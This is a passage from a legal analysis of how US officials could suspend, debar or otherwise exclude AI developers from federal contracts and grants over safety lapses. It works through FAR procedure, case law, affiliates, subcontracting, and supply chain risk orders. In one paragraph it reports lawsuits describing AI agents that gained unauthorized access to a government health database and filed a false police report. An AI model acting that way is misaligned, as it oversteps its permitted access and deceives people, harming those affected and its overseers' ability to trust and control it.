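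Two other suits are further from the grounds in the regulation. In June the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and put children at risk. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies in California. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. The groups list incidents such as an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Their argument is about danger, so an official would still need to connect it to the companies' honesty or their performance as federal suppliers.

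### The campaign to remove Grok from federal use

Of these disputes, only the Grok campaign is directly about federal purchasing. On August 28, 2025, more than 30 groups asked the White House budget office, OMB, to keep xAI's chatbot out of federal agencies. According to Axios (2025), they said Grok was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing. The groups, most of which oppose much of President Trump's agenda, relied on his executive order against "woke AI", which requires the models that agencies buy to be accurate and neutral.

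GSA then signed a government-wide agreement that lets agencies buy Grok through March 2027, according to Common Dreams. The groups wrote again in October, complaining in Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI* that GSA had gone ahead despite their warnings. Public Citizen, the consumer advocacy group that led the campaign, said it received no reply to either letter, according to a Decrypt story that MEXC republished.

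The third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), came on February 2, after users had prompted Grok to make sexualized images of women and children without consent. The groups argued that OMB's guidance requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce a foreseeable risk of severe harm. They asked OMB to suspend Grok under the GSA agreement, investigate how agencies had approved it, and make disclosure of xAI's safety tests a condition of any further federal use. X, the social network that hosts Grok, had said in January it would stop the chatbot from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

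The groups asked the government to stop using one xAI product, not to debar the company. That request is much easier to grant, because OMB could tell agencies to follow OMB's guidance without finding that xAI was dishonest or giving the company the hearing that a debarment may require. The letters also rest on the government's rules for its own use of AI, whereas debarment would need a ground in the procurement regulation.

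xAI might have broken a term of its GSA agreement, which would be the simplest ground if the agreement contained a suitable term. Otherwise the official would probably need the residual ground. The images make a stronger case than the earlier complaints about bias and accuracy, because child sexual abuse material is illegal and a company that failed to prevent it after repeated warnings would look unreliable. But officials weigh remedial measures, so xAI would point to the January restrictions. The groups, for their part, would say that these came only after the harm was widely known.

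### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, could also supply evidence for a debarment. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the agency (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes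 to the design of its models.

The marketing materials are the most relevant part for a debarring official. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and a company that advertised safeguards it did not have would have deceived its customers whether or not it broke its framework. But even proven deception of this kind would not fall under the regulation's "unfair trade practice" ground, despite the similar name.

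How the investigation ends will matter as much as what the FTC finds. If the agency sues in federal court and wins, or settles there on terms that create liability, the debarring official could treat the result as a civil judgment. But many FTC cases end in a consent order that the Commission issues itself, which would not meet the regulation's definition of a civil judgment because no court is involved. If the company admitted nothing, the order would probably not count as an official finding for a suspension either. The official could still ask the FTC for its evidence and use the residual ground.

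The investigation also creates a new risk for both companies, because their answers go to a federal agency. A developer that lied to the FTC about a missed evaluation could face prosecution for making a false statement, even if its promise to run the evaluation was voluntary.

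## Carrying out a suspension or debarment, and the limit on punishment

An official who has found a ground for excluding an AI developer can act before the company has a chance to respond. But the official must also decide whether the government can trust the company now. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". A developer that broke a safety promise last year and has since fixed the problem could therefore avoid exclusion.

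### The procedure

Suspension and debarment follow different timetables.

| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Start of exclusion | The suspension notice | The notice of proposed debarment |
| Time to respond | 30 days after receiving the notice | 30 days after receiving the notice |
| Time to decide | No fixed limit | Normally 45 days after the record closes, if no material facts are in dispute and no suspension is in effect |
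| Length | 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks, unless legal proceedings begin | Generally up to three years, taking any earlier suspension into account |

A case usually begins when a contracting officer, auditor or investigator refers it to the suspending and debarring official. If several agencies are interested, the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee decides which one will lead. According to Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved*, the lead is most often the company's largest federal customer, though it can be the agency closest to the misconduct. A company can also approach the official before anyone refers it.

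The official may then send a pre-notice letter, often called a show-cause letter, asking the company to explain itself. In *Kirkpatrick v. White* (2004), a federal court case from Alabama, the Army's fraud lawyers sent such letters to a contractor and asked for a response before recommending anything to the suspending official. A developer accused of skipping an evaluation would do well to answer fully at this stage, because producing its test records may end the matter.

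If the official is not satisfied, or does not want to wait, they send a formal notice. A notice of proposed debarment must describe the conduct and cite the ground in the regulation. The official cannot add new grounds later without giving the company another chance to respond. The law firm Venable (2017) describes a case in which a federal court in Washington faulted GSA for debarring a contractor named Friedler partly on two grounds missing from its notice. So if an official proposed to debar a developer over a missing biological weapons test, and then learned that the developer had also misreported a cyberattack test, the second allegation would need its own notice.

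The company's response must identify specific facts that contradict the notice, since a general denial is not enough. It must also disclose related civil and criminal cases. If the response raises a genuine dispute over important facts, the agency generally has to let the company appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency can skip this step if the case rests on a conviction or civil judgment, or, for a suspension, on an indictment. A dispute about whether a developer ran a test would clearly be factual, but one about whether its safeguards were good enough is harder to classify because it is partly a matter of expert judgement.

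Courts enforce the right to a hearing. In *ATL Inc v. United States* (1984), the Federal Circuit kept four Navy contracts on hold until the Navy gave the low bidder a proper hearing on its suspension.

In a suspension, however, an agency can refuse to hold fact-finding if the Justice Department or a state attorney general's office advises that it would harm the federal government's interests in a related case. In principle, the California attorney general's office could help deny OpenAI a chance to question witnesses in a federal suspension.

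However, California's lawsuit could not keep such a suspension going. Under the regulation, "legal proceedings" include only criminal cases and civil cases to which the government is a party, and in a federal regulation "the government" presumably means the federal government. An official who suspended OpenAI because of the California complaint would have to lift the suspension after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless someone brought criminal charges or a federal agency sued.

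The official can end a debarment case by debarring the company, dropping the matter, or signing an administrative agreement. The company can also accept a voluntary exclusion, which keeps it out of government business for an agreed period. A debarred company can ask for early release if, for example, new evidence emerges, a court reverses the conviction, or the company genuinely changes its owners or managers. The official can extend a debarment, but not based solely on the facts that originally justified it.

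### Why a "proposed" debarment already excludes

To suspend a company, an official must find that the government needs immediate protection. A proposed debarment has the same immediate effect without that finding. Even an undisputed case can take about 75 days from notice to decision, and the company stays excluded in the meantime.

Under the rules for federal grants, by contrast, a proposed debarment excludes nobody. The agencies that write the FAR considered copying this approach in a rule that took effect on January 17, 2025. The Federal Register (2025) records that only five parties commented, but most wanted the change. One said that a FAR debarment was "imposed" rather than proposed. The critics pointed out that an official who faces an urgent risk can already suspend the company, and they asked why the official should exclude a company before hearing from it if the risk is not urgent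 enough for a suspension.

The agencies replied that contracts and grants have different purposes and sometimes carry different risks. Writing on Mondaq, the procurement lawyer Kara Sacilotto lists their reasons, including that a contractor must meet an exact requirement while a grant recipient typically works toward broader goals. The agencies also denied that officials overuse immediate exclusion, and noted that the new rule formally recognized pre-notice letters as an alternative. Sacilotto calls these reasons debatable. The critics have the better argument, because although the agencies showed that contracts sometimes need immediate exclusion, suspension already provides it.

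The 2025 rule did bring voluntary exclusion into the FAR, let agencies send notices by email, and allow companies to present their case remotely. It also added mitigating and aggravating factors from the grant rules. The older factors were mostly about what a company had done to put things right, while the new ones are mostly about how bad the misconduct was, including whether the company had a history of it, how senior the people involved were, and whether its leaders tolerated it. Potential harm also counts, so a developer that skipped a dangerous-capability test could not rely too heavily on nobody having been hurt.

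These factors apply fully only to debarment. An official considering a suspension may weigh them but does not have to. According to Sacilotto, the current rewrite of Part 9 does not substantively change any of this.

### Present responsibility in the courts

A commenter on the 2025 rule asked the agencies to define present responsibility. The agencies declined, noting that OMB had considered a definition unnecessary in 1987. The meaning therefore comes mainly from decided cases. In a bid-rigging case at HUD, the federal housing department, an administrative judge described the test as the current risk that dealing with the company will harm the government in the future. The official uses past misconduct as evidence in predicting that harm.

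Courts first had to establish that a contractor was entitled to a fair process. In January 1960 the Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal farm agency, suspended the exporter Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation by telegram. The agency suspected the company of using certificates for clean, edible beans to ship beans of doubtful quality to Brazil. More than two years later, it set the exclusion at five years in a letter that gave no reasons.

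Warren Burger, a federal appeals judge in Washington who later became Chief Justice, ruled for the company in *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (Burger, 1964). He accepted that nobody has a right to government contracts and that the agency could debar companies without express permission from Congress. But he held that it could not do so arbitrarily. It needed published standards, and it had to give the company notice of specific charges, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and findings based on the record. Burger also wrote that debarment "is not intended to punish". He saw it as a power the agency needed because it could not work effectively with dishonest contractors.

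If debarment is meant to protect the government, the official has to look at the company as it is now. A federal judge made this point in *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (1976), criticizing an official who had relied only on an inference from the nature of the offense.

The leading case on reform involves Francis Heydt, who owned a company that made military clothing. A federal employee told investigators that Heydt had rigged the bidding for a camouflage trousers contract and had paid the employee $10,000 for his help. Heydt then put the company into a trust run by a banker, and the company argued that this made it trustworthy. The Defense Logistics Agency debarred the company anyway in December 1987.

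Ginsburg (1989), writing for the same appeals court in *Robinson v. Cheney*, upheld the debarment but stated a rule that helps reformed companies. A contractor can pass the test by showing that it has taken steps to ensure that the wrongdoing will not happen again, and it need not dismiss the wrongdoer. Ginsburg cited a company that avoided debarment by keeping a debarred employee away from government contracts.

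Heydt's trust did much less than that. It paid him the company's income, did not forbid him to act for the company, and would end as soon as the agency decided not to debar. Worse, nobody had explained how Heydt made the payments without his staff noticing, so the agency could not tell whether the trust would stop him from doing it again.

Delay can also help a company challenge a suspension, especially if the government kept buying from it in the meantime. By May 1999 the Agriculture Department had evidence that Lion Raisins had falsified raisin certificates. The department then awarded the company five contracts, each of which required finding it responsible, before suspending it in January 2001. The Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2001, in a decision the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the suspension was arbitrary because no new event explained why the department suddenly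 needed protection. Some later courts have followed this decision and others have distinguished it, while some commentators have strongly criticized it.

An agency that keeps awarding contracts to a developer after learning of its safety lapse would create a similar problem for itself. The government could answer that the awards came from other agencies, or from contracting officers who had not seen the evidence, but that answer becomes weaker as the lapse becomes better known.

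### Does debarment punish in practice?

The Supreme Court considered whether debarment is punishment in a case about bankers. A federal regulator had accused John Hudson and two colleagues of arranging loans that secretly benefited Hudson. They agreed to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking unless regulators gave permission. When prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, the men argued that the government was punishing them twice.

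Rehnquist (1997), in *Hudson v. United States*, rejected the argument. He wrote that debarment has not historically been "viewed as punishment" and that a measure does not become criminal just because it deters others. The case was about a ban on working in banks, not FAR debarment, but the reasoning suggests that the government could both debar a developer and prosecute it for the same false statement.

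But *Hudson* settled only what the Constitution counts as a criminal penalty, so the FAR still bars officials from using debarment to punish. An official cannot debar one AI developer in order to deter others, although deterring them is lawful as a side effect.

Critics reply that exclusion often feels like punishment whatever its purpose. Many of them are lawyers who defend contractors and so have an interest in the matter, but some of their evidence is strong. Their best point is that the government can exclude a company before asking for its side of the story. They also point to stigma. In *Gonzalez*, Burger noted that a debarred company may lose bank credit and see its share price fall. Sacilotto cites a 1985 court opinion that called exclusion a "death knell" for a contractor. A frontier developer with many private customers would probably survive losing its federal business, but an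 official finding that it cannot be trusted might worry those customers.

The vagueness of the test makes these problems worse. The Government Contractor's *Is It Time to Define Present Responsibility* (2022) argues that officials can use circular reasoning to debar a company for almost any conduct, by saying that the conduct affects present responsibility, which nobody has defined. This claim goes a little too far, since *Robinson* and the list of factors give officials some guidance. But the vagueness is a serious concern for AI developers because no earlier cases show which safety lapses make a company untrustworthy.

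Political pressure may also influence officials. In *Peter Kiewit Sons' Co. v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1983), a construction company alleged that unfair criticism from Congress had led the Corps to give up its own judgement about a contract. The allegation shows that contractors fear such pressure, but it does not show that the pressure commonly decides cases. If an official debarred an AI developer soon after lawmakers demanded it, the official would need a record showing independent reasons.

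Suing does not always help either. The Agriculture Department suspended Lion Raisins again in September 2004, this time for a year. The company sued within a week, but the suspension ended before the court decided the case. In *Lion Raisins, Inc. v. United States*, Damich (2005) then dismissed the case as moot. He thought a court could normally decide such a case within a year and attributed the delay to problems particular to this one.

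Officials respond to the charge that they use exclusion as punishment by pointing to how they use their discretion. Law360, citing the interagency committee's figures, reports that pre-notice letters increased by 56 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2022 and that the number of administrative agreements tripled in fiscal 2021. These figures are good evidence that officials often look for alternatives to exclusion. They are a weaker response to the complaint about fairness, because a company still depends on the official choosing to send a letter before acting.

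The official would very likely send a large AI developer a letter before doing anything else. The danger of punishment would be greater if the official had already decided to make an example of the company and then treated its reforms as irrelevant.

### How an AI developer could prove reform

Suppose the developer that skipped its biological weapons test now faces a proposed debarment. It has to prove that the government can rely on the company, not that its model is harmless. After *Robinson*, it should begin by explaining how the lapse happened, because the official cannot judge a remedy without knowing what went wrong. A manager may have decided to release the model without the test, or nobody may have noticed that the test was missing.

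Running the missing test is an obvious first step, but it deals with only one model. A new release process would be better evidence, particularly if it required someone outside the product team to confirm that every promised evaluation was complete. The developer should also be able to show that it followed the process for at least one later release.

An outside audit could then establish whether the lapse was isolated. The audit would be of little use unless the auditors could see internal messages and the raw results for earlier models, because the published safety reports alone would not reveal the kind of problem the official is worried about.

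If an executive knowingly approved the release, the company might have to remove that person from safety decisions. This could be difficult if the founder controls the company. A founder who ordered the release, gave up the title of chief executive and kept control of the board would be in much the same position as Heydt.

Halting a release is expensive, which makes it more convincing than a new policy document. But the developer should tie the halt to something the official can check, such as completed tests and working safeguards. A halt that ended as soon as the debarment case closed would look like Heydt's trust.

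Proving reform is hardest for a developer that thinks it did nothing wrong. The official will ask whether its managers accept how serious the misconduct was, yet an admission could help plaintiffs in other lawsuits. OpenAI would face this problem if an official acted on the California complaint while the state's case was still in court. It could tighten its controls while disputing the allegations, and the official should give it credit for the tighter controls. But it would have to describe what happened in enough detail for the official to judge whether they would work.

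### An administrative agreement with a safety monitor

The company and the official could settle the case with an administrative agreement. The Congressional Research Service says the company generally admits wrongdoing in these agreements and accepts remedies such as staff training, outside auditing and government access to its records. It may also have to remove employees from management. The agency can still debar the company if it breaks the agreement.

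In an AI case, the main term could require the developer to pay for an independent monitor who has technical staff and is approved by the official. Before each major release, the monitor would check whether the developer had run the evaluations in its framework and report any gaps to the official. The developer would also have to report serious incidents within a few days and let employees contact the monitor in confidence.

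The agreement should stop the developer from weakening its framework without telling the official first. Otherwise the developer could comply by promising less. The agreement should also specify what the monitor will decide. A monitor can determine whether the developer ran a test, but experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a debarring official has no general authority to settle that question.

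The developer would pay the monitor who checks its work, and few people have the skills for the job without having ties to a major AI company. The official could reduce the first problem by requiring the developer to get the government's consent before dismissing the monitor.

Keeping the agreement secret would also be difficult. The official must normally upload it to FAPIIS within three working days, even if the company proposed it before any case began, as the agencies confirmed in the Federal Register. Freedom of information exemptions could protect some details, which would matter if the agreement described how to test a model for biological weapons knowledge.

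An administrative agreement can include terms that the debarring official could not impose by order. The FAR gives the official no power to regulate how a developer releases models to the public, but the developer can agree to change its whole release process to stay eligible. This flexibility makes an agreement a better fit than debarment for most safety lapses. The terms should still be clearly connected to the government's interests as a customer. If an official used the threat of exclusion to control products that no agency buys, the developer could reasonably say that it was being punished, or regulated without a law.

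## How far an exclusion reaches: affiliates, subcontracts and grants

A debarment applies to the whole company unless the debarring official limits it. It also bars the company from federal grants and restricts what other contractors may buy from it. But it does not automatically cover the company's owners, and agencies may still be able to get its products through another party.

In a hypothetical case, an official has debarred an AI developer, Marlow, for skipping a promised biological weapons test of its model and hiding the fact. Marlow's parent company sells satellite images to the government. A cloud company owns 20 percent of Marlow and resells its model to federal agencies. A defense integrator, a contractor that assembles systems from other firms' products, has built the model into planning software for the Army. A university uses a Defense Department research grant to pay Marlow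 $200,000 a year for access to the model.

### Divisions, parents and shareholders

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the official can limit a debarment to particular divisions, organizational elements or commodities. This option would matter far more to Google, which sells agencies cloud services and office software as well as Gemini, than to Marlow, which sells only a model. If Google's lapse was in how it tests models, a debarment limited to its AI models would be easier to defend as protection for the government than one that covered everything. The official would still have to decide whether to include office software with Gemini built in.

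Marlow's parent is a separate legal entity, so the debarment does not cover it by default, but the official can add it as an affiliate. Two companies are affiliates if one controls or can control the other, or if a third party controls or can control both. Signs of control include shared managers, owners, facilities and employees. To debar an affiliate, the official must name it specifically, send it written notice and let it respond. Marlow has to list all its affiliates when it answers the notice of proposed debarment, which makes them easy to find.

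The regulation does not require the official to show that an affiliate did anything wrong. Excluding Marlow's parent would make sense if the parent could take over Marlow's business and sell agencies the same model. It would do little to protect the government if the parent only sells satellite images and leaves Marlow to run itself. Even a parent that is not excluded may have some trouble with its next bid, because although the rewritten Part 9 on the *FAR Overhaul* site treats affiliates as separate companies, it requires contracting officers to consider an affiliate's performance and integrity if these could reflect badly on the bidder.

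The cloud company is a harder case. A 20 percent stake does not usually bring control, though vetoes or special voting rights might. Marlow runs its models in the cloud company's data centers, which an official could call shared facilities, but thousands of other businesses also rent servers from the company without being controlled by it.

Marlow could not easily avoid the debarment by re-forming under a new name. Organizing a company after the debarment with similar managers, owners or principal employees is a sign of control, though the official would still have to name the new company. Read literally, this test might also cover a rival lab founded by senior researchers who resigned from Marlow over the skipped test, but an official would have no good reason to name that lab.

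### When one party answers for another's conduct

An official can also impute conduct, which means treating one party's misconduct as another's. The official can hold a company responsible for an employee's "seriously improper conduct" if the employee was doing the company's work, or if the company knew of the conduct and let it happen. Accepting the benefits of the conduct counts as evidence that the company knew. Marlow could not put all the blame on the manager who hid the missing test, because managing the release was that manager's job.

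The official can also impute Marlow's conduct to any executive who took part in it, knew of it or had reason to know of it, and can then exclude that person by name. The regulation also lists shareholders, but the list includes the phrase "or other individual", so the cloud company could argue that the rule covers only people.

The FAR allows one company's misconduct to be imputed to another only if the two are in a joint venture or similar arrangement. If Marlow and the integrator had formed a joint venture to sell the planning software, the integrator could be held responsible for the skipped test if Marlow skipped it on the venture's behalf, or if the integrator knew and went along with it. An ordinary subcontract probably would not count as a similar arrangement.

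The rules for federal grants go further. The Code of Federal Regulations' *OMB Guidelines to Agencies on Government-wide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)* (2024) allow an official to impute one organization's improper conduct to another that has the power to "direct, manage, control or influence" it, even if the conduct is not "seriously" improper. A shareholder with 20 percent of a company and a seat on its board can surely influence it. Because an exclusion under the grant rules also applies to contracts, an official could in theory use those rules to exclude the cloud company from contracts when the FAR's imputation rule would not allow it.

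This would be an aggressive move. The cloud company would reply that its influence over Marlow's strategy did not extend to testing, and that the official had chosen the grant rules to get around the FAR's limits. Unless the company knew about the skipped test, the official would also struggle to explain why the government could no longer trust it.

### Subcontracts and the off-the-shelf exception

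A federal contractor may not enter into a subcontract above $45,000 with an excluded company unless it has a compelling reason. The rewritten Part 9 keeps the rule and the amount. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.409 Contract clause* requires contracting officers to include the rule, through standard clause 52.209-6, in any contract worth more than $45,000.

The contractor initially decides whether it has a compelling reason to use an excluded subcontractor. Before signing the subcontract, it must tell the contracting officer in writing the subcontractor's name, what it knows about the exclusion, why it wants to go ahead and how it will protect the government. It generally doesn't need the officer's permission, but some subcontracts require government consent. For those, the officer must refuse unless the head of the agency gives compelling reasons in writing for consenting.

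The rule has an exception for commercially available off-the-shelf items. When the exception was introduced, the Federal Register (2010) explained that contractors could buy such items from suspended or debarred firms, and that those firms would not have to disclose their status. The exception is sensible for purchases like office chairs, but it could matter much more for AI, because a cloud company that resells a model unchanged may be selling an off-the-shelf item.

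The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.209-6 Protecting the Government's Interest When Subcontracting With Contractors Debarred, Suspended* (2025) defines an off-the-shelf item as an "item of supply" that is a commercial product, that companies sell in substantial quantities on the commercial market, and that the government gets without modification.

A frontier model may not meet this definition. Marlow sells access to its model to millions of customers, but access over the internet looks more like a service than an item of supply. The cloud company may instead get a licensed copy from Marlow and run it on its own servers. That looks more like a product, but Marlow may license copies to only two or three cloud companies, which is hardly a substantial quantity. The cloud company would answer that the model is the same product however customers reach it. This argument is reasonable, but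 a cautious lawyer would ask the contracting officer before relying on it.

The exception clearly does not cover a version that Marlow has altered for the government, for example by making it refuse fewer requests in classified work. It is less clear whether the exception covers the standard model when it runs in a separate government data center. The cloud company would argue that it does, because only the model's location has changed.

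If the exception applies, Marlow's debarment does not stop agencies from ordering its model from the cloud company, because the ban on new orders applies to contracts with Marlow and the cloud company is not excluded. However, Marlow's staff could not help make the sale, because an excluded company may not deal with the government as another contractor's agent or representative.

Even if the exception does not apply, an extra layer of resale may have much the same effect. In contracts for commercial products or services, the contractor does not have to pass clause 52.209-6 down to its subcontractors. Suppose an agency buys from a software reseller, which buys from the cloud company, which buys from Marlow. The reseller's subcontract is with an eligible firm, the cloud company, and the clause does not bind that firm when it buys from Marlow.

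This is a serious weakness in debarment as a response to unsafe models. An agency that wanted to stop using Marlow's model would have to decide separately not to buy it from any seller. A debarring official could ask Marlow to stop supplying resellers for federal use, but only as a term of an administrative agreement.

The integrator has fewer options because its planning software is made for the Army and is not a commercial product, so the clause applies to subcontracts at every tier. If Marlow adapted the model for the software, the integrator could not sign a new subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason and a notice to the officer. Its reason might be that replacing the model would delay the Army by a year. If the integrator uses the standard model, it can try to rely on the off-the-shelf exception. In either case it may keep its existing subcontract, whereas a supply chain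 risk order could require it to remove the model.

### Grants and cooperative agreements

Contracts and grants have separate exclusion rules, but since August 25, 1995, an exclusion under either set has barred a company from both. The legal basis is Executive Order 12689 and a 1994 statute. Marlow therefore loses access to grants, cooperative agreements, loans, loan guarantees and subsidies as well as contracts. The exclusion also covers some arrangements that involve no transfer of federal money. It does not normally cover environmental permits, so Marlow could still get one for a new data center.

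Unlike a proposed debarment under the grant rules, one under the FAR immediately blocks new grants as well as new contracts. An official who wants to affect a company's research funding quickly therefore has a reason to start with the FAR.

The grant rules also restrict what grant recipients buy. A university may not use grant money for a contract of $25,000 or more with an excluded company unless the agency makes an exception. The general rules do not exempt off-the-shelf items, though an agency's own regulation can exempt some types of transaction. Oddly, the Army's integrator may be able to keep buying Marlow's standard model for a weapons planning system, while the university cannot sign a new $200,000 agreement to use the same model for chemistry. If the university knowingly signed one, the agency could refuse to cover the cost, end the grant or debar the university.

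The university could try to buy the model through the cloud company instead, but whether it can depends on which agency made the grant. The Defense Department's version of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonprocurement Debarment and Suspension* (2007), covers only the university's own contracts, so it would not bar Marlow from being the cloud company's subcontractor. The housing department, HUD, covers contracts of $25,000 or more at every lower tier, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Covered Transactions*. NASA's rule, the strictest of the three, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What contracts and subcontracts, in addition to those listed in 2 CFR* (2013) and forbids subcontracts with excluded firms at any tier and for any amount.

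Officials can also exclude individuals. If the official excluded the manager who hid the missing test, that manager could not begin work as the principal investigator on a federal grant, even at another institution. Marlow's other scientists still could, because excluding a company does not by itself exclude its employees.

### Other transaction agreements

It is much less clear whether the exclusion covers "other transactions" such as the Defense Department's 2025 deal with OpenAI. According to Morrison Foerster (2023), defense spending through other transactions totaled more than $37 billion from 2019 through 2021.

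The agencies that wrote the 2025 debarment rule rejected a commenter's request for language on other transaction agreements because these agreements fall outside the FAR, according to the Federal Register. The grant rules may cover them, because they define a nonprocurement transaction as any transaction except a procurement contract, and an other transaction seems to fit that definition. But those rules are only guidance until an agency adopts them. The Defense Department did not adopt them for prototype projects under its main other transaction authority, and addresses those projects in a separate document.

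So debarring Marlow might not prevent the Pentagon from signing a new prototype agreement with it. Officials could still check the exclusion list and refuse to sign, and they might be embarrassed to do business with a company that another part of government had just called untrustworthy, but neither is a legal bar. This matters because a frontier developer might first sell to the military through this type of agreement.

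### Contracts already running

Agencies may keep existing contracts with an excluded company unless the agency head directs otherwise. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency can terminate a contract for default, if the company has broken its terms, or for the government's convenience. Contracting staff, technical staff and lawyers are supposed to review the decision first.

But unless the agency head finds compelling reasons in writing, the agency may not add work to the contract, exercise an option or extend the term. Nor may it place orders under a GSA schedule, or order more than the guaranteed minimum under an indefinite-quantity contract. If Marlow had an indefinite-quantity contract with a $200 million ceiling and a $2 million minimum, and no agency had ordered anything yet, the debarment would limit orders to $2 million. Similarly, under the grant, the university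 may finish its current agreement with Marlow and may extend the time at no cost, but may not otherwise renew it.

The drafters probably did not foresee the problem with AI subscriptions. If an agency's contract gives it access to Marlow's latest models, a new model released during the term is arguably not new work. The agency could then receive an untested model from a company debarred for releasing one. The agency should at least ask for the test results before it switches to the new model.

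The table assumes that the official has debarred only Marlow and that nobody has granted a waiver.

| Party | What it may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | Win new federal contracts, grants or cooperative agreements; take new orders or extensions, beyond any guaranteed minimum | Finish existing contracts; sell off-the-shelf items to federal contractors; possibly sign prototype other transactions |
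| Parent company | Nothing, unless the official names it as an affiliate | Bid for contracts, though officers may weigh Marlow's record |
| Manager who hid the missing test | Nothing, unless the official excludes the manager by name | Work for another contractor or on a federal grant |
| Cloud company | Sign a new subcontract above $45,000 for a modified model, without a compelling reason and notice | Sell its own services; resell the standard model if the off-the-shelf exception applies |
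| Defense integrator | Sign a new subcontract above $45,000 for an adapted model, without a compelling reason and notice | Keep its current subcontract; buy the standard model if the exception applies |
| University | Spend $25,000 or more of grant money on a new contract with Marlow | Finish its current agreement; pay Marlow from its own funds; under a Defense Department grant, buy through the cloud company |

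## Supply chain risk orders as a faster way to exclude

Unlike debarment, a supply chain risk order could remove Marlow's model from the systems that already use it. Officials can also issue one quickly. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic two business days after announcing he would.

That speed might appeal to an official who wanted to act against a developer for a safety lapse. But Congress wrote these powers to protect government systems from spying and sabotage, and Hegseth used them against a company that insisted on keeping limits on its model's use.

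### The three statutes

The oldest of the powers, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Defense Secretary or the head of a military department keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used to handle intelligence or command troops. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack, according to Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion.

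Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and state in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also explain the decision to Congress, but does not have to warn the supplier. If the secretary limits disclosure of the reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest or in federal court.

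The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created the other two powers. Judge Gregory Katsas describes the first, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The head of any agency can use it to exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts, but must make the same two written findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. One permitted action is to find that a company is not a responsible source because of supply chain risk, so this power overlaps with the contracting officer's responsibility determination.

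The definition of risk in section 4713 is broader than the one in section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. The agency normally has to notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond before acting. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can act first and give notice as soon as practicable.

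The third power, 41 U.S.C. 1323, can cover many agencies at once. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, recommends an order that excludes a supplier from future purchases or makes agencies remove products they already use. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

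The government issued its first order under section 1323 in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed the act. The Director of National Intelligence barred the products of Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases and from some of the government's most sensitive systems. Anthropic's case did not involve this section. The government had issued no such order against the company by early May 2026, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

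Both powers under the 2018 act allow some secrecy. Officials must give the supplier the information behind a recommendation, but they can withhold what national security or law enforcement requires. A supplier can challenge the final decision only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days. The government can show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

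### How they compare with debarment

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Section 1323 | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Defense Secretary or the head of a military department | Head of the buying agency | Secretary of Homeland Security, Defense Secretary or Director of National Intelligence | Suspending and debarring official |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk from an adversary | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk from any person | A supply chain risk, after the council's recommendation | A ground in the regulation, and a lack of present responsibility |
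| Supplier's chance to reply | None in the statute | 30 days before the decision, or afterward if the matter is urgent | 30 days before the decision | 30 days after the notice, with a hearing if important facts are in dispute |
| Court review | District court, unless the secretary limits disclosure | D.C. Circuit only | D.C. Circuit only | Federal courts |
| Length | No fixed term | No fixed term, with yearly review | No fixed term, with yearly review | Generally up to three years |

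A supply chain order saves officials time in preparing the case for exclusion. A debarring official needs evidence of past misconduct that fits a ground in the regulation, while an official who issues a supply chain order predicts a future danger, and judges are reluctant to second-guess such predictions. The order does not necessarily take effect sooner than a debarment, because a notice of proposed debarment already excludes the company.

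An official can therefore use a supply chain order where debarment would be impossible. No debarring official could have excluded Anthropic for refusing to accept a contract term, because that refusal is not misconduct.

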